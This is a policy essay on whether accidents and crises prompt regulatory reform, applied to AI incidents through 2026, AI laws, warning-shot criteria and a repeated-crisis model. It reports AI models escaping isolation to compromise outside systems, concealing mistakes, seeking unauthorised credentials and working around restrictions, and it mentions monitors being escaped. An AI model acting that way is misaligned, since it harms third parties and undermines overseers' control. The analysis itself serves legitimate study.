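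Neither study offers much evidence on accidents caused by companies. An earthquake can't itself be regulated, and there is usually no manufacturer to blame or to lobby against a new requirement. Preparing for floods mostly takes money and planning, while a stricter licensing rule restricts an organised industry. Reform after natural disasters could be less likely because there is no one to blame, or more likely because no industry opposes it, so it isn't clear which way the results would need adjusting for accidents caused by companies.

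### Financial crises and economic reform

Economists have tested the claim that crises cause reform for longer than anyone else. In *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, Drazen and Easterly (2001) found that countries with extremely high inflation later did better than countries with moderately high inflation. The same was true of the black-market premium, the gap between the official exchange rate and the street price of foreign currency. They found no such pattern for budget deficits, trade deficits or shrinking economies.

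So the kind of crisis matters as well as its size. Very high inflation makes delaying reform costly, as in the war-of-attrition model, whereas a government can pass the cost of a budget deficit on to future generations. Easterly and Drazen suggest that the pattern of foreign aid may also help explain their results. The study's main weakness is that it infers reform from better economic performance, which can have other causes.

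The economists Abiad and Mody argued in 2005 that shocks may trigger reform when they change who holds decision-making power, according to *Policies in Hard Times* (Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues, 2021). This resembles the prediction that redesign tends to accompany a change in decision-makers.

Gokmen and colleagues then measured the policies directly in 70 countries from 1973 to 2006, a period that included 306 crises, mostly bank failures, high inflation and government defaults on foreign debt. They scored each country from 0 to 1 in seven areas, with a higher score for fewer government controls, and tracked how the scores changed in the five years from the start of a crisis.

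| Area | Change in democracies | Change in autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | +0.005 | −0.014 |
| Tariffs | +0.014 | +0.012 |
| Payments for foreign trade | −0.022 | −0.072* |
| Telephone and electricity networks | −0.014 | −0.012 |
| Banking | −0.019 | −0.077* |
| Securities markets | −0.004 | −0.064* |
| Movement of capital across borders | −0.028 | −0.080* |

*Statistically significant.

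Crises had no significant effect on reform in democracies. The margins of error allow for an average increase of at most about 0.04 in any area. Autocracies brought back controls after crises. Gokmen and colleagues suggest that autocratic rulers feared losing power and tried to please established business interests. They think that in democracies, political instability and pressure from the International Monetary Fund pushed governments in different directions and left policy unchanged.

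In this study, reform means removing government controls, which is almost the opposite of adopting stricter safety rules. A government that limits risky foreign borrowing after a crisis gets a lower score, even if the limit is sensible. The banking score combines deregulation with stronger oversight, since it rises when a country removes interest-rate controls and when it improves bank supervision. The study therefore shows that crises do not reliably bring liberalisation, but it can't show whether they bring better regulation.

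Its sample also ends before the 2008 crisis, and more than half of its observations fall within five years of a crisis, which leaves few calm years for comparison. *Do Crises Induce Reform?* (2017), a review of this research, concludes that economists still do not fully understand how a crisis would lead to reform.

### How large the average effect could be

Attention rises after a disaster in nearly all of this research, but it fades quickly. Kahn counted 52 mentions of Three Mile Island in congressional hearings in 1979 and 1980, and only three in 1987 and 1988. *New York Times* coverage of the disasters in the study had almost ended after three years. Completing a statute or a major agency rule can easily take longer than that.

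The effect on enacted rules is much smaller, at least where researchers have measured it. A mass shooting raises the number of gun laws its state passes by an estimated 9%, and the clearest part of the increase is in laws that loosen restrictions. An average state passes about 2.6 gun laws a year, so if every mass shooting led to just one extra law tightening gun control, the increase would be nearly 40%. The estimate is imprecise, but it does not support the idea that reform almost always follows.

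An average effect near zero can result from opposing changes that cancel out. If a disaster led half of the affected states to tighten their rules and the other half to loosen them by the same amount, the average would be zero even though every state had changed. Something like this seems to happen with gun laws, where legislators use a crisis to pursue policies they already favoured. Crises might therefore often open rules to change but still be a poor way to correct them.

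Extreme events may have larger effects. Laws tightening gun control increased only after shootings with ten or more deaths, and economies improved most clearly after extreme inflation. Both results are consistent with the threshold in Fernandez and Rodrik's model. But the evidence on shootings is very limited, and Nohrstedt and colleagues found no such pattern across countries. Rodrik's objection would also apply to a threshold chosen after seeing the response.

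The methods probably miss some real reforms. Luca and colleagues looked one year ahead, so a similar study of fires would have missed the approval system for tall buildings that Britain introduced six years after Grenfell. Counting votes also leaves out regulators' orders, such as those the NRC issued after Fukushima. The studies are therefore consistent with a modest average increase in stricter rules, and perhaps a large one after the worst disasters, but they don't support the probability of reform close to 1 that the reply to the lock-in worry requires.

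That conclusion is weakest for industrial accidents, the kind of disaster that matters most for safety regulation. Kahn's five disasters are the only industrial accidents in this research, and all five were famous. A better test would be to take every industrial accident above a fixed level of harm, record changes to both statutes and agency rules over the next five or ten years, and note whether each change tightened or loosened regulation.

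## The AI record: incidents since 2023 and the rules that followed

No AI system has yet caused a disaster on the scale of the Grenfell Tower fire or the 737 MAX crashes, so the AI record can't show how such a disaster would affect AI law. There have been many smaller incidents, and the responses follow a rough pattern. Companies usually change their own practices within days or weeks of an incident becoming public. Regulators can act about as fast if they already have the power to stop a product. New legislation either takes more than a year to pass or fails.

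### Eleven incidents and the responses

The last column of the table shows how strong the evidence is that the incident caused the change. The evidence is strong if the people who made the change gave the incident as their reason and the change deals with the same failure. It is moderate if they also had other reasons or had already started work on the change, and weak if the only link is that the change came after the incident.

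| Incident | Change within the company | Change in binding law, or a regulator's order | Evidence of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023: ChatGPT exposes some users' data | New privacy notices and age checks | Italy suspends the service after 10 days, for four weeks | Moderate |
| October 2023: a Cruise driverless car drags a pedestrian | Cruise stops all driverless rides | California suspends its permits after 22 days | Strong |
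| October 2023: fake nude images of Texas schoolgirls | No clear change | Federal law after 19 months | Moderate |
| January 2024: calls to voters in a faked Biden voice | The voice tool's maker bans the account | Federal ruling against such calls after 18 days | Moderate |
| February 2024 and April 2025: two teenagers die by suicide after long use of chatbots | Parental controls, and limits on minors' chats | California law in October 2025 | Strong |
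| January 2026: Grok makes sexualised images of real people | xAI restricts the image tool | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok temporarily | Strong |
| July 2026: OpenAI models break into Hugging Face's systems | Training pause, stricter isolation and monitoring | Bills in Congress, questions from the European Commission | Strong for security changes, moderate for the pause and the questions, mixed for the bills |
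| September 2026: an OpenAI research model gains limited internet access | Training pause until 1 October | None known | Strong |
| October 2026: Anthropic reports unintended actions on real websites | No live internet access in internal evaluations | None known | Strong |
| October 2026: critical flaws in PHP | Emergency fixes | None known | Strong |
| November 2026: Waymo cars enter a closed stretch of freeway | Waymo pauses freeway rides nationwide | California bars its cars from freeways | Strong |

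Five of the eleven incidents date from July 2026 or later. The Oil Pollution Act passed 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, so it is too early to count the lack of statutes after these recent incidents as failures. The list also leaves out incidents that didn't make the news, a weakness it shares with any list of remembered cases.

No complete list of AI incidents exists. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that public databases rely on news reports, which favour sudden, dramatic events covered in English. They searched one database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of such conversations rose from two to at least 10,014, mostly because a few records summarised many cases at once,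 such as a statement by OpenAI about its users. The figures do not show whether chatbots had become more dangerous or whether more people were using them and reporting problems.

### Regulators who could already stop a product

On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the cars' safety. Cruise stopped its driverless rides in the rest of the country two days after that, and General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024.

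On 11 November 2026, California barred the driverless cars of Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, from freeways, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Several Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on a freeway, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its freeway rides nationwide. The company says the incident caused no collisions or injuries. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. A near miss was therefore enough to bring a restriction even on a company with a good record by its own figures, though the restriction was narrow and the cars kept running on city streets.

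In both cases the regulator acted before the company stopped its rides elsewhere, so companies don't always move first. A suspended permit also makes each day of delay expensive for the company, as the grounding of the 737 MAX did for Boeing. No American agency licenses general-purpose AI models in this way, so in July 2026 OpenAI had no permit to train or test models that an agency could have suspended.

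Other authorities moved quickly by applying existing laws to AI. Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT ten days after a fault exposed some users' chat titles and payment details, but it also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on Italians' data and no way to keep children out. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission ruled 18 days later that a 1991 law on automated calls covered AI-generated voices. It had already done much of the work, having opened an inquiry into the subject two months before the calls. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, within about two weeks of the first wave of complaints about sexualised images.

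California also passed a law that lets police officers issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. It took effect in July 2026, almost three years after the Cruise crash. The link to the crash is weak, because San Francisco officials had already been complaining for a long time about driverless cars blocking fire engines.

### Young people and chatbots

A 14-year-old in Florida died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. The company announced new protections for minors that October, the same week his mother sued. A 16-year-old in California died in April 2025, his parents sued OpenAI in late August, and OpenAI released parental controls about five weeks later. Both companies acted soon after the lawsuits made the deaths public, but months after the deaths themselves. Character.AI didn't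 end open-ended chats for users under 18 until November 2025, 21 months after the first death.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 in October 2025. The law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind minors at least every three hours that they are talking to software and should take a break. The Florida teenager's mother had campaigned for the bill, which is good evidence that his death helped to pass it.

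Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the same day. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. That would have come closer to a redesign, since a company would have needed grounds for thinking its product safe before offering it to a child. Newsom objected that the bill might effectively ban minors from using such products at all. The duties that became law were less burdensome for companies, as the theories of reform would predict.

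Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and those of eight other states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and in some cases assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI replies that it has built protections for different ages and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. The suits may force changes without a new statute, but the companies had already introduced their main controls for minors before any of these states sued.

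### OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of the usual safeguards reduced for the test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the models accessed a limited amount of private data and that OpenAI described the event as its most severe of this kind.

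According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could resume. By 18 August it had also imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, for the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

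OpenAI also extended its automated monitoring, which had not covered every training run or other use in which a model had access to tools. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being watched. The monitoring relies partly on the reasoning that models write out as they work. Fortune (2026) cites research showing that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect what drives a model's behavior. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew about this risk.

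The incident probably didn't cause the training pause on its own. On 7 August, OpenAI judged from early evidence that a coming model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and it gave this as a second reason for the pause. Either development might have been enough, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

Astra also tested OpenAI's framework, under which the company promises to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI left much of the Astra work suspended but continued training and evaluations that met its new security requirements. It can argue that those requirements were the safeguards the framework called for. It also announced that it would revise the framework, which Axios reported in August as a rewrite of the company's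 safety rules. Because the framework is voluntary, OpenAI can decide whether to tighten or loosen a rule just as it begins to constrain the company.

### The second pause, and who checked the repairs

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble before the July incident. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that the company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed, and had then written new tests. In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. Fried and Sabin describe models that concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use and uploaded files to public websites. OpenAI promised to publish straightforward cases within six business days. The new policy came soon after the Hugging Face incident, but about eleven months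 after the oldest of the six cases.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again on 20 September. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the pause followed disclosures that AI agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. The accounts are compatible, since Beaumont does not say the disclosures caused the pause. Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI had meanwhile delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks but, according to the company's head of safety systems, "didn't quite meet the bar."

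Some of the changes have outlasted the pause. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to proceed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the pause began, called them an "aspirational north star" and cautioned that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Introducing them comes close to a redesign within the company, because a safety case puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The change took about two months, and OpenAI still both writes the argument and judges it.

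Outsiders have been able to check only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested the monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents for three weeks and found several ways an agent could escape it. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but Reuters reports that they had not verified the fixes. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning runs were not monitored when the testing began. But in August OpenAI had written that its earlier monitoring focused especially on frontier runs of this kind. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the company extended the monitoring shortly before the July incident. This is a good reason for caution about companies' accounts of their own reforms, including those about Anthropic below.

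### Anthropic, Meta and the European Commission

Other developers had similar incidents that summer. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model under development had hacked another organisation's system during outside testing (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). Anthropic, which had deliberately run its models without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test, also had incidents (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

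The two leading companies reacted differently at first. A few days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic argued that its safeguards were strong enough to continue with its most capable models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It supported this with a 186-page risk report. By 1 September, Axios was reporting that Anthropic had paused some work after its own incidents and had already resumed most of it under new safeguards. Anthropic thus did not halt its main models in response to the Hugging Face incident, although both companies faced the same kind of danger.

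After reviewing its own records, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, a version of Claude had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic responded quickly once it found the problem, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

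The European Commission has more power over these companies than any American regulator. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act of 2024 set that date, so the incidents did not create these powers. In mid-October The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) described questions the Commission had sent both companies about how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

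That is much slower than California's action against Cruise, even though the Commission also had its powers before it began asking. Unlike California, the Commission does not issue a permit that it could suspend. Some lawyers also argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers tests inside a company. If they are right, the Act does not apply to the tests in which these incidents happened, and only an amendment or a court ruling could settle the matter.

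### The PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI tools would exploit them before websites could install the fixes. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

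By 26 October attackers had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. The episode was a near miss that got the underlying weakness repaired, unlike the Morris worm of 1988. But it is a marginal test of AI regulation, because the developers would have fixed flaws this serious however the researchers had found them, and AI helped the defenders as well as worrying them.

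### What Congress has and hasn't passed

Congress has passed one law after AI incidents like those in the table. In October 2023, a student at a Texas high school used AI to make fake nude images of classmates. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the Take It Down Act the following June and named one of the girls as a reason for it. The House passed the bill 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. The law makes publishing such images a crime and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them when a victim asks. The cause was easy to understand, Melania Trump campaigned for the bill, and several large technology companies supported it. The law placed little burden on AI developers, and even with hardly any opposition it was signed 19 months after the incident.

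The incidents of 2026 have so far produced bills. On 23 July, members of the House unveiled one that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents it as a response to the Hugging Face incident. The speed suggests that its sponsors had drafted at least some of it before the incident, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

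It is less clear what prompted the Senate draft, which Stan reports would give AI companies a duty of care as well as create a power to block unsafe models. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse links the wave of proposals to the summer's cyber incidents, but also cites people with knowledge of the negotiations who told the news site Semafor that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was the main motive. The researcher had left over fears about AI getting out of control, so the incidents may have contributed indirectly. In mid-September, less than two months after the House bill appeared, Semafor's Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that there was almost no chance left to pass something before the November elections.

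The boldest proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, has not become law either. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) explains that the bill would outlaw AI far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a new federal department. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

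This fits the prediction that redesigns which create large losers fare worst, but the bill is a weak test of whether incidents lead to regulation. A public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence had been circulating since October 2025, nine months before the Hugging Face incident, so the bill's supporters had reasons that didn't depend on the incident. Bills this sweeping also rarely pass within three months. If this bill or a milder version were still stuck after several more incidents, that would be stronger evidence that incidents have little effect.

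OpenAI itself now argues for binding rules, citing the July incident as proof that the whole industry needs stronger standards. In its September 2026 policy agenda, it also promises to build voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support." Khanal and colleagues worry about this kind of move, in which the largest companies have their own solution ready when a policy window opens. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI wants the government to be able to investigate serious incidents itself, and says voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" (LawAI, 2026). He has the better case, because METR's findings differ from OpenAI's own description of its monitoring.

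### Changes that no incident prompted

The most important laws on frontier AI, the EU's AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, came before the incidents of 2026. Legislators acted mainly on forecasts of what AI might do, so these first laws did not require a disaster. But a first law does not have to displace entrenched rules, and no incident in the table has yet led a legislature to rewrite any of the three.

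Companies have also changed their rules in quiet periods, and not always towards more caution. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety framework its commitments to pause development unilaterally if safeguards fell behind. It argued that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on. No accident had shown the commitments to be mistaken, and no regulator had to approve the change. A public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" later mentioned the removal, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

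On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped those commitments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He also said Anthropic would hold back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He said no incident had prompted the training delay.

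That may be true of any single incident, but the delay is weaker evidence than the February decision that change can happen without a crisis. The delay followed five months of disclosures by Anthropic and its competitors, questions from the European Commission, and the critical statement, which had gathered more than 1,000 signatures by late November. Any of these could have influenced the company, even if none was the immediate trigger. The delay may also have little effect. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

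## Whether AI policy can rely on disasters to revise its rules

The incidents of 2026 changed how AI companies test their models, but no legislature has yet rewritten a frontier AI law because of them. Some people would accept that for now and count on a worse accident to force the revision. They assume that a disaster will lead to the right correction and that people will still be able to make it afterwards.

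### The case for waiting

People who write rules before a technology has failed have to guess how it will fail, and California's SB 53 seems to show that they can guess badly. The law took effect in January 2026, but it did not cover the attack that July in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls the omission a mistake.

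Accidents also produce evidence that debate can't provide. In 1967 a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal. Engineers concluded that it probably started in damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen, and NASA rebuilt the spacecraft. Six of the seven crews it later sent to land on the moon did so.

An accident can also weaken opposition to regulation. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after its models attacked Hugging Face it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. No one had died, so an accident doesn't have to be deadly to change a powerful opponent's position.

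Finally, societies have recovered from the harms AI has done so far, and there may be many more chances to learn. A contributor to the forum discussion *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* expects AI systems to fail on a large scale in ways that look malicious, for example by embezzling money or threatening their users, and thinks this will convince most people that there is a serious problem. If so, legislators who wait will see which dangers are real and can avoid regulating the others. This matters because rules can also hurt people, for example by delaying a useful medicine.

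### What waiting costs

A policy that relies on disasters to revise its rules exposes people to danger, usually without giving them a say. A medical trial also exposes people to danger in order to learn something, but the participants consent, and the researchers stop once they know enough. The passengers on the second 737 MAX to crash had neither protection. This objection applies when officials know about a weakness and leave it alone because an accident would make it easier to fix, but not when they revise a rule after an accident that nobody foresaw.

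Developers may also learn less from AI accidents than NASA learned from Apollo 1. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that NASA's engineers understood every part of their rocket, whereas AI developers retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. This slightly overstates the problem, because developers can at least find the safeguard that failed. OpenAI, for example, could isolate its models more strictly without knowing why they had attacked Hugging Face. But such a fix may work only until a model finds another way out.

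The public may also learn the wrong lesson, or none. If an AI system killed hospital patients by tampering with their equipment, the first reports might blame a power cut or a faulty software update, and many people would stop following the story before investigators found the real cause. In the supplement's scenario, a terrorist makes a pathogen with AI's help, and AI companies then argue that the world needs better AI for defence as soon as possible.

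COVID-19 is a precedent for AI policy. Scientists still dispute whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but that possibility had not led to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous by August 2025. In May 2025, five years into the pandemic, President Trump suspended US federal funding for the riskiest work until officials had written a new policy. This was a partial step by one country, and a later president can reverse it.

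The most serious objection to relying on disasters is that the worst one could come first. After bank failures, reactor accidents and plane crashes, there was always a government left to rewrite the rules. The supplement argues that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that its developers could stop and learn from. Any disaster that people survive would therefore come from a weaker system and might teach them little about the stronger one. Many researchers reject the forecast behind this argument, but anyone who finds it even somewhat plausible has a reason not to wait for a disaster, and that reason doesn't apply to bank capital rules.

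### Eight criteria for a useful warning shot

An analysis published in 2026 lists eight criteria an event would have to meet to make governments act against the danger of superintelligence. Its authors want an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI, and they count a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action. The table gives the criteria and summarises how they apply them to a pandemic that someone causes with AI's help.

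| Criterion | What it requires | AI-assisted pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Plausible, because models can already help more people to develop dangerous pathogens |
| Timely | It happens while people can still prevent something worse | Doubtful, because governments would be busy with the pandemic while AI development continued |
| Visceral | People feel its effects | Met |
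| Sudden | It happens too fast for people to get used to it | Met |
| Unexpected | Its audience had not thought it plausible | Met |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did | A major problem |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Mostly absent |
| Response available | A worked-out policy has well-placed supporters | Not assessed, since it depends little on the kind of event |

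An event has to disrupt ordinary life to be visceral, whether or not it is technically impressive. Hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, and few people outside the security field remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, damaged no equipment but led to fuel shortages and panic buying, and the White House got involved.

People would probably not blame AI for a pandemic, even if AI had helped cause it. Nobody has settled where COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza began, and a virus may carry no sign that AI helped design it. An AI company's records might show who had asked for help, but the company may have deleted them or prefer to hide them. A careful attacker could also split the work across several accounts or use a model that no company monitors.

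These points are about proof, but the criterion depends only on what people believe. Attackers also make mistakes. In March 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway. Police raided the cult's buildings two days later, and within five weeks Japan had outlawed making or possessing sarin. A pandemic would be harder to trace because it could spread for weeks before anyone suspected an attack. But the link to AI would be clear enough if police arrested the attackers with their chatbot conversations still on a laptop, so attribution looks more uncertain than unlikely.

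The paper predicts that people would want more AI after a pandemic, because it could help with vaccines and monitoring. This is probably right, but stricter safety rules don't require people to turn against AI, as a halt to its development would. Governments tightened aircraft certification without turning against flying. A legislature could likewise require stricter tests for biological misuse while voters remained enthusiastic about AI in medicine. A pandemic would therefore be more likely to prompt a revision of safety law than a halt to AI development, though millions of people might die before the law changed.

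The framework also makes success look unlikely for almost any event, because it sets eight conditions. If each had an 80% chance of being met and they were independent, all eight would be met only 17% of the time. In practice they overlap, since a sudden event is often visceral too, so the real figure would be higher. Some conditions may not be necessary, since Congress passed a law within five weeks of the Chatsworth train collision even though it was a familiar kind of accident. The paper concludes that there may well be no warning shot that gets an appropriate response. Its criteria make that believable, but nobody has tested them on past disasters, and they partly repeat the historical conditions for reform, such as clear blame and a ready solution.

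### A model of repeated crises

The risk that reform fails and the risk that a crisis is unrecoverable compound each other, and a simple model quantifies the effect. Suppose serious AI crises happen one after another, and each is unrecoverable with probability *q*. A recoverable crisis brings adequate reform with probability *p*, and otherwise the rules stay the same until the next crisis.

In any one crisis, the chance of an unrecoverable event is *q* and the chance of reform is (1 − *q*)*p*. A crisis that brings neither only postpones the outcome. The chance that the unrecoverable event comes before reform is therefore its share of the two:

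*q* ÷ (*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*)

With *q* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.5, this is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.45), or 18%. If only a quarter of recoverable crises bring adequate reform, it rises to 31%.

| Chance that a crisis is unrecoverable (*q*) | *p* = 0.25 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 18% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 63% | 46% | 30% |

The 31% is about three times *q* because society would go through an average of about three crises before reaching one of the two endings. Even if reform never failed, a 10% risk would remain because the first crisis could be unrecoverable.

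These inputs are invented, and nobody has measured *q* for AI. Someone who estimates *q* at one in a million can wait for accidents without much fear of the worst case, though the accidents would still hurt people. The answer also depends on several of the model's assumptions.

- Crises keep coming until one of the two endings. If AI turns out to cause few serious crises, the risk is lower.
- Only a crisis brings reform. Governments have also made rules in quiet periods, which lowers the risk.
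- Adequate reform removes the danger for good. If a later government can weaken the rules, the risk is higher.
- The probabilities never change. If *q* started at 5% and doubled with each crisis as models became more capable, the risk at *p* = 0.25 would be about 46%. With *q* fixed at 5%, it would be 17%.

The model also leaves out small incidents, which legislators can learn from. If ten of them happen before each serious crisis, and each has a 2% chance of bringing adequate reform, the risk drops from 31% to 18% with *q* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.25. Doubling *p* would reduce the risk by the same amount. But small incidents can also make people complacent. If they brought no reform and halved *p*, the risk would rise to 47%. The effect of small incidents therefore depends largely on whether anyone collects them and acts on them.

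### What aviation learned from near misses

Aviation's best-known system for learning from near misses came out of a disaster. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the other airline. After the crash, the FAA created a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976.

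Pilots, controllers and mechanics have sent more than two million reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes the reporters' names, and the FAA generally won't fine or suspend someone for an unintentional violation that the person reports within ten days. Flying has become much safer since the system began, but engines, navigation and training improved over the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the reports.

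Collecting data on near misses doesn't guarantee that anybody will act on it. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that helicopters and airliners there had previously come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times in a little over three years. The FAA already had this data but permanently closed the helicopter route only after the collision.

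The management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in experiments that people judge a manager whose project escaped failure by luck almost as favorably as one whose project went well. People who knew about earlier lucky escapes also took greater risks. With Peter Madsen, they later studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines became safer after accidents and after near misses with obvious danger, but not after near misses without a clear warning sign.

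A comment quoted in the discussion of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* makes a similar point about the Cold War. Some people hear of the times when commanders almost launched nuclear weapons and conclude that the danger was never great, because none of them did. A report on an AI incident should therefore explain how much worse the incident could easily have been.

### What the AI laws count as an incident

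Officials can learn from a near miss only if they hear about it, and current AI laws rarely require developers to report one. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), two versions of New York's RAISE Act, and the EU AI Act as Sidhu and colleagues describe it.

| Law | Must a developer report an event that did no harm? | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Generally not, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
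| SB 53 | Only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days |
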